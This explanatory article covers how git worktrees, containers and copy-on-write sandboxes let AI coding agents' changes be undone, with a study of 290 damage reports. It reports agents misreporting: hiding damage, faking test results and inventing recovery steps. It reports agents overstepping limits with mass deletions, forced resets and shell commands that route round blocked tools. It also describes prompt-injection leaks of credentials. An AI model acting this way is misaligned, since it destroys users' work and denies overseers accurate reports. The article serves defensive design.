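# How sandboxes let the work of AI coding agents be undone: git worktrees, containers and copy-on-write filesystems

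## What makes an agent's action reversible?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor and a shell. It reads code, changes it, runs the tests and uses the output to choose its next step. Many agents run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so a wrong command can destroy work. One remedy is to give the agent a copy of the project inside a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what a program can reach or change. The user can then discard the agent's mistakes by deleting the copy.

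Several tools can supply the copy. A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to an existing repository of the version-control program git. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. A copy-on-write filesystem shares one stored copy of the data until someone writes to it, then makes a private copy. These tools differ greatly in how much of a computer they cover, and deleting a copy undoes only the changes made in it.

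### What happens when an agent runs a command

A language model produces only text. A separate program, the harness, runs the tool calls in that text. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Codex and Cursor are other harnesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The user starts a session in a project directory and types a task. The model answers with a tool call, the harness executes it (sometimes after asking the user for approval) and feeds the result back, and the model issues its next call. A session can last hundreds of rounds.

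The harness implements the built-in tools that read, write and search files, so it can identify the path each call touches. The shell tool is much less transparent because it passes a line of text to the command interpreter, which starts programs whose behavior depends on their own code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could.

A command's wording is a poor guide to its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the usual way to compile a project in the language Rust. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key (the file that lets them log in to other machines) and change their shell settings, while the approval prompt shows a routine build command. Similarly, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code is in that script. Filtering commands by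 their text fails for a related reason, since a rule against `rm` doesn't block `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete files. Commands can have unexpected effects even without an attacker, because package managers routinely write to directories far from the project.

Neither the user nor the agent can reliably list beforehand what a command will change, so any undo method that depends on such a list is at a disadvantage.

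### Inverse actions, backups and copies

The most obvious way to undo an action is to perform its inverse, such as changing a renamed file back to its old name. This works when an inverse exists and somebody knows everything that happened. Overwriting a file, however, destroys the information that the inverse would need. Anthropic recommends this method as a fallback when Claude Code's automatic restore skips a file because it is a symbolic or hard link, telling users to have Claude reverse its own edit or to do so by hand. That seems fine for a small edit that is still visible in the conversation.

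Programmers can also build a better undo into a single application. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) discusses an e-mail store that could recover from more kinds of mistake than the paper's own general-purpose system. However, programmers have to write this kind of undo separately for each application, and the e-mail store allowed some inconsistency, such as delivering a message again after its reader had deleted it.

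Restoring a backup requires an earlier copy of whatever changed, not an inverse of the action. The difficulty is saving everything that will be needed. Claude Code saves a file's contents before its editing tools change it, so the user can later rewind those edits. It does not track files that shell commands modify, so a rewind leaves those as they are. Sun and colleagues saw the same gap among system administrators, who manually saved every file they expected a change to affect but overlooked some that it did affect.

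Saving the whole disk makes it possible to restore every file on it, but rolling the disk back to noon erases everything written since noon, including work that had nothing to do with the agent. Other programs may also have read the damaged files and acted on them before the rollback. Undoing the bad program's work then means undoing the work of every program that relied on it, which Sun and colleagues call "cascading aborts".

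When an agent works on a copy, its writes never reach the original files, or the base. The changes are reversible by construction, because deleting the copy undoes them and nobody has to know what the agent did. Keeping good work takes more effort, since someone has to accept the changes and move them from the sandbox into the base, which may have changed in the meantime. (Systems papers call this step "commit", which is not the same as a git commit.) Sun and colleagues think that letting programs write directly and repairing the damage later suits settings where rollbacks are rare and a failed merge is intolerable. Coding agents are closer to the opposite case, since users often throw away attempts and developers routinely merge changes.

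### A working definition

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) uses the term "recovery boundary" for the line around the state that a rollback restores. Let s be everything inside that boundary and w everything outside it, including other files, other processes, databases, remote services and other people's inboxes. An agent's action turns (s, w) into (s', w'). A rollback restores s but leaves w' as it is, giving (s, w'). The sandbox has undone the action only if w' = w.

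*Safe to Resume?* uses a more detailed model than the pair (s, w). It divides the agent system into components, such as the conversation, the tool runtime and the project files, and a checkpoint (a saved state the system can return to) covers some of them. In a rollback, the other components may keep their current state, restart or be rebuilt from another source, while the outside world stays as it is. The pair (s, w) puts everything the checkpoint doesn't cover into w, which is enough for asking what a rollback has undone.

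Products differ widely in what they save. Among those Wu and colleagues examined, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves messages and intermediate results; the coding agent Cline saves project files; and E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, saves a whole filesystem and the memory of running processes. Even restoring a checkpoint of every component doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world.

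Clocks advance and colleagues keep working, so w changes even when the agent does nothing. The equality should therefore be read as a comparison with the w that would have existed if the agent had not acted, ignoring differences that nobody would want reversed.

An action can spoil the equality by two routes. It can write directly to state outside the line, or it can send something across the line to a program or person who then changes. A third danger arises later, when changes move from the sandbox to the base, since the base is itself part of w when the agent works on a copy. This gives three conditions:

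- **Every write is captured.** Whatever the agent's commands change, including changes made by programs that those commands start, must land inside the recovery boundary.
- **Nothing leaves.** A request to a remote service can alter that service without touching a single local file. A secret that gets out is the plainest case, because, as Zhong and colleagues observe, nobody can make its recipient unread it.
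- **The base stays untouched until someone accepts the changes.** A sandbox that synchronises its files back automatically has altered the base before anyone has looked. It also matters who accepts. In YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, only the user can do so. Once the changes are in the base, deleting the copy no longer undoes them, and the user is back to backups and inverse actions.

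Even a command that only reads a file can fail the capture condition, because Claude Code records each tool use and its result in a transcript under the user's home directory, outside the project. This rarely matters unless the file contains a password, which could then end up in the transcript too.

### Containment is a different property

Sun and colleagues describe two ways a sandbox can handle a dangerous write. It can restrict the write, either by refusing it or by suppressing it and reporting success. Or it can redirect the write to a private copy of the file and serve later reads from that copy. They treat restriction as a last resort because most complex programs break when they can't read back what they wrote to a file.

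People use the word "sandbox" for both restriction, which contains an agent's actions by limiting where they can have effects, and redirection, which makes those actions reversible. Confusing the two can lead to serious mistakes.

Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands restricts what a command can do but cannot undo what it has done. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the running process, so, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains, they hold even when a command does more than its name suggests. This solves part of the `cargo build` problem, since the hostile build script can no longer rewrite the user's shell settings. But Anthropic also states that sandboxed commands can write to the working directory by default, and that directory is the real one. A command can therefore delete all the source code there without exceeding its limits, and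 the sandbox keeps no earlier copy to restore. Zhong and colleagues say that such sandboxes only limit the "blast radius".

A sandbox can also make everything on its disk reversible while barely limiting the agent's reach. An example is a virtual machine whose disk the user can reset in seconds, but which has an open network connection and contains a set of cloud credentials.

An agent's actions are reversible only if all the state it can change, whether by writing to it or by sending it something, lies inside the recovery boundary, however much state there is. Containment limits how much state the agent can change. A sandbox can copy a project but not a stranger's mail server, so it usually has to block access to the server. It also has to restrict both files and network. Anthropic argues that an agent with free network access could send out SSH keys, while one with free access to files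 could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. A reversible sandbox therefore needs some containment, but containment alone can't undo the changes an agent makes.

### One task with six effects

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove an unused phone-number field from a small web application. The agent removes it and causes six effects in the process.

| Effect | Where the changed state lives | What reversing it by hand would take |
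|---|---|---|
| 1. It edits a tracked source file | Project directory, with earlier versions in git | Fetching the last committed version, at the cost of any uncommitted edits |
| 2. It overwrites `.env`, a file of local settings and passwords that git ignores | Project directory, with no copy in git | The old contents, from a backup or from memory |
| 3. It installs a package and so changes a package cache | The user's home directory | Clearing the cache and downloading again |
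| 4. It drops a column in a database served from the host | The database server's own storage, outside the project | A database backup, since adding the column back gives an empty one |
| 5. It leaves a development server running | Memory, plus a network port | Finding the process and stopping it |
| 6. It submits a test form, and a hosted service sends an email | The service's records and the recipient's inbox | Nothing will do it; the developer can send an apology |

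Now suppose the agent worked in a complete copy of the project directory and the developer deletes the copy. The recovery boundary ran around that directory, so the original source file and `.env` never changed. The other four effects are in w', so they remain. The project also has a new problem, because its original source code still uses a column that the database no longer has.

A wider sandbox boundary would make more of the agent's actions reversible. If the sandbox held a copy of the whole filesystem, discarding it would also undo changes to the package cache, and a database started inside the sandbox would be deleted with it. But no sandbox on the developer's machine can undo an email the agent has already sent.

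### Untrusted programs before coding agents

The idea of working on a private copy predates coding agents. Sun and colleagues wanted to let users try downloaded freeware, software patches and new configurations without risk. They credit the concept of one-way isolation to earlier work on databases and file systems, which had not implemented it, and they built an implementation for Linux. A program inside their environment reads the host's real files but writes to a private area. A virtual machine normally isolates in both directions, so the program runs in a different environment from the user's own. At the end, the user reviews a list of changed files and either discards or commits the changes.

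As a test, the group planted an attack in a photo-album program, making it add a new key to the file that controls who can log in over SSH. The change was easy to spot in the list, and aborting the run left the filesystem in its original state. The overhead was typically below 10%, but reached 18% on one benchmark that creates and deletes many files.

Accepting good changes was harder. The system merged them automatically only if the result would match running the whole session at once at the moment of acceptance. To check this, it verified that the first read of each file inside the environment came after the last change to that file outside. A trial upgrade of a web server failed the check because of conflicts over files such as the server's logs. The researchers dropped the changes to the logs and accepted the rest. For e-mail, they proposed a proxy that would hold outgoing messages until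 the user committed, but conceded that it would not work for a program waiting for a reply.

Three years later, in *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude*, Jain, Shafique and colleagues proposed running everyday networked programs, such as browsers and mail readers, in copy-on-write environments all the time. The user could discard a whole environment or commit chosen files from it. For convenience, Solitude also let programs write directly to selected directories in the base, which breaks the condition that the base stays untouched. Because users might accept malicious files by mistake, Solitude logged what other programs did with shared files and used the log to trace and repair the damage. It was weaker against leaks because it did not track communication over the external network. To protect secrets, Jain and colleagues suggested denying the program read access to sensitive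 files.

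## How much of the damage done by coding agents is permanent?

In about 40% of the publicly reported cases whose outcome is known, some or all of the affected data was lost for good. The figure comes from what Zhong and colleagues describe as the first systematic study of the damage coding agents do to people's files, which they carried out before designing YoloFS.

The researchers collected 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues filed on GitHub, where many software makers take bug reports. The rest were 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

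They classed 158 of the reports as incidents, meaning confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, meaning someone had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact yet. The impact figures, including the 40%, cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports that don't give the relevant fact. Nearly a quarter of the 207 are exploits, which may not have hurt anyone.

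### What users could get back

The 40% is made up of 23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss. In another 31%, recovery was easy, for instance with a single git command. In the remaining 29%, recovery took the user substantial effort, such as restoring from backups.

The individual reports suggest that recovery depended less on what the agent did than on whether a good copy existed somewhere it hadn't touched. When Codex deleted a 2,200-line source file that it judged unnecessary, the owner restored it from offline backups. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted a backup of a project's git history, and the user could recover the commits only because the filesystem had kept a snapshot. Other users had kept their recovery data where the agent could destroy it. Claude Code once ran a recursive delete from the top of a repository instead of from a build folder, which removed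 the `.git` directory and at least 76 commits that the user had not pushed to another machine. In another case, Cursor deleted a project's files and then crashed, and the crash destroyed the checkpoints needed to restore them.

Git can restore only what someone has committed, and agents have often destroyed uncommitted work with git commands. `git reset --hard` makes the tracked files match a chosen commit and throws away any later edits to them. In one case, Claude Code ran it and erased two days of a user's work on infrastructure code. Gemini CLI combined it with `git clean`, which deletes files that git doesn't track, and wiped out 11.5 hours of work. Codex discarded a user's unrelated edits to make its proposed change look tidy.

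Making a copy first doesn't help if the copy is bad. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. But it had copied only the zero-byte placeholders that iCloud leaves on a disk when the contents are stored online, and the user lost 110 documents.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44% of cases, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Overwriting includes replacing working code with stubs and emptying files. Cline, for example, replaced a `.env` file with a single setting, destroying every other credential in it. A safeguard that only stopped deletions would have missed the largest group.

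In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project directory, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Discarding a disposable copy of the project would not have reversed the harm outside the directory.

### Damage that nobody noticed

Undo is only useful if someone notices the damage in time, and agents often fail to report it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time. In one of these, GitHub's Copilot erased a file's contents and then reported that no problems had occurred. In 21% of cases the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised. In the other 11% it did what the researchers call lying, by claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there, faking test results or making up recovery steps.

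Users did better, noticing the damage at once in 83% of the cases where this is known and later in 10%. In 8%, the affected person never found out (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Those cases come from security researchers, who typically describe attacks that steal credentials silently. But people complain only about damage they have noticed, so a collection of complaints will mostly contain cases where someone noticed. How often agents quietly damage files without anyone reporting it is unknown.

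### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

The researchers classified the causes of all 290 reports, including the weaknesses. They traced problems to the model in 168 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports have more than one cause, so the numbers overlap between and within the three groups.

| Where the problem arose | Cause | Reports | Example |
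|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | The user asks Copilot to delete the files it created, and it deletes all the project's code |
| Model | Instructions not followed | 56 | Claude Code discards three days of saved work with a command that the user's written rules forbid |
| Model | Prompt injection (an attacker's instructions planted in material the agent reads) | 21 | A poisoned web page leads Gemini to send the contents of `.env` to an attacker |
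| Harness | Failed guardrails | 147 | A rule stops the built-in reading tool from opening a file, and the agent prints the file with the shell command `cat` |
| Harness | Rigid policies | 130 | Free write access to the project lets an agent overwrite a file of credentials |
| User | Automatic approval | 80 | The user turns prompts off because a session would otherwise bring hundreds |
| User | Uninformative approval prompts | 31 | Codex displays only the first command in a chain, and the user approves them all |

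Some wrong actions came from misinterpreting the task, but in 27 reports the model interpreted the task correctly and used the tool incorrectly. One agent trying to delete a file named `~` deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands an unquoted `~` to that directory's path. In 28 reports, the harness condensed a conversation that had grown too long, and the user's rules dropped out of the text that the model received. A better model alone would not fix this.

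These causes combined in one Cursor case, where the agent ran a Windows delete command with broken quoting and wiped more than 350 GB from the user's D: drive. The user had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project. Neither stopped the deletion, because the agent used the shell, where the harness's rules for its own tools don't apply. The researchers found this loophole in 77 reports.

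Harness makers try to close the loophole with filters that check each shell command against a list of patterns. Codex has about 120 such rules and Claude Code about 150. These filters judge a command by its text and not its effect, a weakness that appears in 52 reports. They also approve familiar commands that do something unexpected. Claude Code treated some uses of `sed`, a text-processing program, as read-only, but `sed` has a subcommand that writes to files, which attackers could use to write anywhere. Text matching also interrupts harmless work. One version of Claude Code's editor extension put a change-of-directory command in front of every shell command, so the commands no longer matched the patterns that users had approved, and users kept getting permission prompts.

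Frequent prompts make users review requests less carefully. One person kept approving Claude Code's deletion of configuration files without reading the requests. Even careful users struggle to review long commands, and Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations. If the user chooses to stop being asked about `sed -i`, which edits files in place, that permission covers every later edit made with it.

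Stricter limits can have the same result. In 41 reports a sandbox did not fit the work, often because it blocked something legitimate, such as a test suite or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offers to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user reportedly disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

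### Limits of counting complaints

The study gives no rate of damage per session because nobody knows how many agent sessions the 290 reports were drawn from. It also doesn't rank the products. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but those counts depend on how many people use each product, what they use it for, and where they report problems.

The 40% is probably higher than the permanent share of all agent mistakes, because people are more likely to post about losing a drive than about restoring a file in ten seconds. Damage that nobody noticed also goes unreported, which lowers the figure by an amount that can't be estimated from public reports.

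A harness contributed to 218 of the reported problems, but some of those problems destroyed nothing. In one, for example, a user complained that Codex on Windows asked for approval of every shell command. The number of times a harness let real damage through is therefore smaller.

Zhong and colleagues first analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, including those 100, so its labels could be compared with the human ones. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined their definitions, but they don't state how often the agent and the humans agreed.

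People who report damage can also blame an agent for something another program did. One user reported on GitHub that Claude Code kept wiping out uncommitted changes. According to an update relayed on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the user later traced the losses to their own tool, which was running on the same machine and regularly reset the directory to match a remote copy. That report is not among the 290.

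Finally, the study is about files. It was not designed to count emails sent by mistake or records deleted from a hosted service.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, after the study period, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that the post had since disappeared, and the press coverage is based on that one person's account.

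The developer had apparently tried to work on copies. According to TechRadar's retelling, *I broke something*, the task was to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a set of copied files used for testing.

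The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, according to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another directory, and these pointed to the live project. Claude Code wrote a Python script to delete the old mirror. The script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of link, so it followed them and deleted files in the live project. It deleted 55,550 files, of which only the 7,332 in the mirror were meant to be deleted.

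If the account is accurate, the mirror failed the condition that every write must land inside the recovery boundary. It looked like a separate copy but contained 614 paths into the base, and only the agent's instructions and its own script protected the real files from the cleanup. At about 540 deletions a second, the developer could not realistically have intervened. Claude Code's rewind would not have restored the files, because it does not cover changes made by shell commands.

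The developer couldn't restore the files from the local git repository because the script had damaged that too. Git's index, its list of tracked files, still held 7,221 paths, but the folder that stored their contents was gone. The agent reported the damage in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Reddit users blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub, which would have preserved whatever had been pushed there. Some suggested trying file-recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, so the loss may not have been permanent.

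Other large deletions have made the news since the study ended, including one reported in August 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. An earlier loss also involved junctions. One of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes how Claude Code, while removing some git worktrees on a Windows machine, followed the junctions inside them and permanently deleted the user's profile folders.

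## What does a git worktree isolate, and what does it share?

A git worktree gives an agent its own copy of a project's tracked files, the files that git keeps versions of. All worktrees of a project share one history, one set of branches and, by default, one set of git settings. The agent also still works on the same computer with the same permissions. Deleting a worktree therefore undoes changes to the files in it, but very little else that the agent did.

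### How git builds a worktree

Git stores a project's history in a directory named `.git` at the top of the project. This directory contains objects, which hold the commits and the contents of every committed file, and refs, which are names that point to commits. A branch is a ref that moves forward with each new commit. The directory also records the state of the working directory. `HEAD` records the branch or commit the user is working on, and the index lists what will go into the next commit.

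The command `git worktree add` attaches another working directory to the repository. In an example from Git's manual (2025), the repository is in `/path/main` and the user runs `git worktree add /path/other/test-next next`. Git creates the new directory and fills it with the files of the branch `next`. It also creates a private directory for the worktree's own `HEAD` and index, at `/path/main/.git/worktrees/test-next`. In the new working directory, `.git` is a small text file that points Git to the private directory, and from there Git finds the original `.git` directory.

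| State | Own or shared | What this means for an agent in the worktree |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the working directory | Own | Its edits don't appear in the main directory |
| `HEAD` and index | Own | It can switch branches and prepare commits without disturbing the user |
| Objects | Shared | Its commits are available in the main directory at once |
| Branches and tags | Shared | It can delete or move the user's branches |
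| Stash (changes that someone has set aside) | Shared | It can apply or delete changes that the user set aside |
| Configuration | Shared by default | A setting it changes applies in every worktree |
| Hooks (programs that git runs at set moments, such as before a commit) | Shared | A hook it writes also runs when the user commits |

Worktrees share almost all refs. The exceptions are those under `refs/bisect`, `refs/worktree` and `refs/rewritten`, which git uses for temporary or local purposes. The stash is a shared ref, so JetBrains' coding agent Junie uses `git stash` to carry uncommitted changes into another worktree. Worktrees also share the hooks in the common directory, according to Git's repository layout documentation.

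Git normally prevents two worktrees from having the same branch checked out. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, which documents the Codex app, explains that both worktrees could otherwise move the branch at the same time and lose commits. Codex starts its own worktrees on a commit with no branch attached (a detached `HEAD`), so they don't clutter the user's list of branches.

### From creation to merge or removal

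If the developer from the phone-number example created a worktree by hand, the whole session might look like this:

```
git worktree add -b drop-phone ../drop-phone main
cd ../drop-phone
# the agent edits files and runs the tests
git add -A
git commit -m "Remove the phone-number field"
cd ../app
git merge drop-phone
git worktree remove ../drop-phone
git branch -d drop-phone
```

The first command creates a branch called `drop-phone` at the latest commit on `main` and checks it out in a new directory. Uncommitted edits stay in the original directory. When the agent commits, git writes the new objects to the shared repository, so nothing needs copying before the merge.

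Running `git merge` accepts the changes, so the developer should review them first. If `main` has gained other commits in the meantime, git combines the two sets of changes and stops if they conflict. The last two commands delete the directory and the branch name, which are no longer needed after the merge.

To reject the work, the developer skips the merge and runs `git worktree remove --force ../drop-phone`, followed by `git branch -D drop-phone`. Both commands override a safety check. Without `--force`, git won't remove a worktree that has modified or untracked files. With a lowercase `-d`, it won't delete a branch whose commits haven't been merged.

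### How harnesses use worktrees

Harness makers use worktrees mainly to let several agents work on a project at once. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* gives the example of one session building a feature while another fixes a bug. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command that gives the same task to several models, each in its own worktree, so the user can pick the best result.

In Claude Code, `claude --worktree phone-field` creates a worktree in `.claude/worktrees/phone-field/` inside the project, on a new branch named `worktree-phone-field`. Users can also ask for a worktree during a session. A session can start subagents to handle parts of a task. A subagent can have its own temporary worktree, which Claude Code deletes if the subagent finishes without making changes.

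By default, Claude Code starts a worktree from the main branch on the remote server, so the worktree doesn't include commits that the user hasn't pushed. A setting makes it start from the user's current commit instead. Codex starts from a branch that the user selects and can include uncommitted changes.

A new worktree also lacks the files that git ignores, such as `.env`, and the application may not run without them. Claude Code copies any ignored files that the user lists in `.worktreeinclude`. Cursor runs a setup script, and the examples in its documentation install dependencies and copy `.env` from the main directory. One example then runs `npm run db:migrate`, which changes the structure of a database. If the copied `.env` contains the address of the developer's usual database, the script will change that database before the agent has done anything.

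Cursor also advises against using symbolic links to share installed dependencies with a worktree, because this can cause problems in the main worktree. The 48,000-file deletion spread through similar links.

Claude Code has checks meant to keep an agent inside its worktree. It blocks its own editing tools from changing files in the main directory, and it blocks shell commands that run there or point git there. It also rejects a command unless the text shows that any git operation will stay in the worktree. But these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, and Anthropic acknowledges that they won't stop `cp` or a shell redirect from overwriting a file in the main directory. Preventing such writes depends on the user's ordinary permission and sandbox settings.

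Agents don't always stay within their worktree. *How Claude Code Broke My Git Worktree* describes an incident in which the agent damaged files outside the worktree where it had started. The article promotes a competing tool, but the incident is consistent with the gap that Anthropic describes.

### What disappears with a worktree

Committed work usually survives the removal of a worktree because the commits are in the shared repository and a branch still points to them. If someone deletes the branch too, the commits remain until git's routine cleanup deletes them, which by default may happen once they are two weeks old. Until then, a user who knows a commit's identifier can attach a new branch to it, and `git fsck` can search for commits that nothing points to. The search is harder than usual because removing the worktree also deletes its private directory, which holds its reflog, the record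 of where `HEAD` has been.

Stashed changes survive as well. If the agent added a file to the index but didn't commit it, git has stored the contents as an object, and `git fsck` may find them, though without the file's name. Git has no copy of untracked files or of edits the agent never added to the index. Ignored files are the easiest to lose, because git doesn't count them when it checks for unsaved work. Git will remove a worktree with a newly edited, ignored `.env` without requiring `--force`.

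*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes a loss of this kind. Gaubert, a developer at the software company Mergify, asked Claude Code to remove one stale worktree whose directory no longer existed. The agent did so with `--force`, then mentioned that about 30 worktrees had accumulated and offered to remove the ones Gaubert didn't need. Gaubert agreed, expecting it to sort through them first. Instead, it ran `git worktree remove --force` on every one. This deleted all 29 active worktrees, along with several half-finished features. The agent pointed out that the branches still existed, but they held only the committed work.

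In February 2026 an agent cleaning up after a code audit removed an earlier session's worktree. According to the project's notes (*worktree ownership boundary*), the branch could be restored from a commit identifier, but any uncommitted changes were lost.

Harnesses can also delete worktrees automatically. Cursor keeps up to 25 per machine by default and removes older ones. Worktrees that users made by hand can count towards the limit. In the forum thread *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary*, users reported in 2026 that worktrees they were still using had vanished. Cursor's staff pointed to an open bug report and the cleanup settings, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

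Staff did confirm a different fault. *Archiving an agent deletes its worktree immediately* reports that archiving a chat in Cursor removed its worktree, often within about 30 seconds, even if the user had the worktree open in the editor. *Archiving an agent deletes its dirty worktree without confirmation* adds that a single keyboard shortcut could trigger this and that unarchiving the chat didn't restore the files. Cursor's staff advised users to commit their work or run `git stash push -u` before archiving. Both methods store the work in the shared repository, so deleting the worktree doesn't affect it.

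Another Cursor bug damaged the shared repository. Cursor had created worktrees from a commit on a user's branch. When it cleaned them up, it force-deleted every branch containing that commit, including the user's own, according to *Cursor's WorktreeManager force-deleted my git branch when cleaning up agent worktrees*. A reply in the thread confirmed that the cleanup code worked this way.

Other harnesses do more to protect work when they delete worktrees. Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees that it manages and saves a snapshot before deleting one, so the user can restore it. When a session ends, Claude Code asks the user before removing a worktree that contains changes, untracked files or new commits. Its periodic sweep of old subagent worktrees skips any with unsaved files or unpushed commits. Anthropic also says that when Claude Code removes a worktree on Windows, it deletes any junction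 inside the worktree but not the files the junction points to. That protection doesn't apply if the agent writes its own deletion script.

### A worktree is not a security boundary

Git's worktrees suit a trusted programmer who is doing two things at once, such as the one in an older edition of Git's manual who has to make an emergency fix in the middle of a messy refactoring. That programmer's computer doesn't need to be protected from the commands they type.

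An agent in a worktree keeps all the user's privileges, and it competes with other programs for network ports. In the forum thread *How to work with worktrees?*, a Cursor user complains that agents in different worktrees all try to use a development server on port 3000. Worktrees often share package caches too. pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, recommends a setup for multiple agents in which each worktree has its own dependency folder, but the package contents come from one store on disk.

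The shared `.git` directory creates a less obvious risk, because an agent has to write to it to commit and it also contains the hooks. On Hacker News, the developer sbysb described a setup that let agents write only to their worktree, git's common directory and a few tool directories. Another commenter asked whether an agent could still plant a hook that would run outside the sandbox the next time the user committed. The developer replied that the setup blocks writes to the hooks and git's configuration files. An agent could still put malicious code in an ordinary source file, but a reviewer would see it among the changes.

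Configuration matters because it can contain commands. A filter driver, for example, is a shell command that git can run on files as it checks them out. Claude Code used to run a repository's own filter drivers when it created a worktree. It now skips them because, as Anthropic notes, anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have added one. As a result, in projects that use a filter to fetch large files, new worktrees may contain only placeholders for those files until the user downloads them.

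Worktrees can also share permissions. If a user in a worktree tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, Claude Code usually saves that permission in the main directory. The command then runs without a prompt there and in every other worktree, even after the user deletes the worktree where they gave permission.

Putting the worktree in a container would limit the agent's reach, but the two tools combine badly. Upsun's *git worktrees for parallel ai coding agents* reports that the `.git` file breaks git commands inside containers. By default that file contains an absolute path to the original repository, which leads nowhere if the container can see only the worktree. Making the original `.git` directory available fixes git but exposes the shared branches and hooks again. (Upsun sells preview environments, which it presents as the solution.)

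### Are worktrees enough?

In *I was wrong about AI agent sandboxing*, Tran (2026) argues that git worktrees are all most people need for coding agents. Tran had planned to give each agent a disposable copy-on-write filesystem but came to see this as needlessly complex. Developers already have git and trust it. If the agent succeeds, they commit its work, and if it fails, they delete the directory. Tran leaves microVMs, small virtual machines built to start quickly, to companies that run untrusted code at scale.

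sbysb thinks worktrees are a great boundary for changes "but not behavior". Sbysb's team therefore runs its agents under nono, a tool that enforces limits from outside the harness. Agents can reach only approved network addresses. They can open pull requests on GitHub but can't merge them, and a proxy supplies the access tokens so the agents never see them. McQuaid, in *Sandboxes and Worktrees*, makes a similar division. McQuaid, who maintains the package manager Homebrew, uses worktrees to run agents in parallel and a separate macOS account with few privileges to protect everything else.

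Tran is right that a worktree handles the ordinary failed attempt, in which the agent writes bad code and the user wants the old code back. Developers also already know the tool. But Tran also claims that an agent can corrupt its local environment without affecting the main directory or other agents, which is true only if the environment is entirely inside the worktree. Databases and package caches are usually not, and harm beyond the project directory was common in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

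Tran disagrees with sbysb and McQuaid less in practice than Tran's headline claim suggests. Tran also recommends bubblewrap, a lightweight Linux tool that restricts what a program can see, and sbysb and McQuaid both keep worktrees for handling changes. They differ mainly over whether the restriction is optional. For an agent that runs shell commands unattended, sbysb's argument is stronger, because a worktree alone doesn't stop the agent from writing elsewhere.

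### Checkpoints inside the harness

A worktree lets the user discard a whole attempt, but going back three prompts within that attempt requires a checkpoint. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints and, by default, deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

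Wang and Zheng point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) that rewinding still doesn't undo changes made by shell commands such as `npm install`, which downloads a project's JavaScript packages. If an agent edits the source code to use a new library and then installs the library with that command, rewinding removes the edits but leaves the library. The project ends up in a state that never existed during the session.

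Rewinding misses more edits when more agents are running. Most subagents' edits stay in place, even though subagents use the harness's own editing tools. Edits from a concurrent session normally stay too, unless both sessions changed the same file. Anthropic tells users to keep using git for permanent history.

A harness can also use git to make the checkpoint. jif-oai's *feat: git tooling for undo* describes a method for Codex based on "ghost commits". The harness saves the project's files as a commit that no branch or tag points to and records the commit's identifier. To undo later changes, it restores the files from that commit. Neither step changes the user's visible history.

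This method saves the state of the files regardless of what changed them, so it can reverse an edit made by a shell command. It leaves out ignored files unless the harness includes them, and it can't restore anything outside the project. Wang and Zheng likewise criticize harnesses that rely on git's stash because it doesn't capture every change to the filesystem.

### The six effects in a worktree

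Suppose the agent that removed the phone-number field had worked in a worktree, and the developer then deleted the worktree and its branch. The edit to the source file (effect 1) would be gone, and the original file would never have changed.

Effect 2 depends on how the developer set up the worktree. If the worktree had its own copy of `.env`, the agent overwrote only that copy. If it had a symbolic link to the original, the agent overwrote the original, and the developer's real settings and passwords are lost.

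The other four effects remain, as they did when the developer deleted a complete copy of the project. The copied `.env` may even have led to the loss of the database column by giving the agent the real database's address.

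## How does a copy-on-write filesystem keep the original intact?

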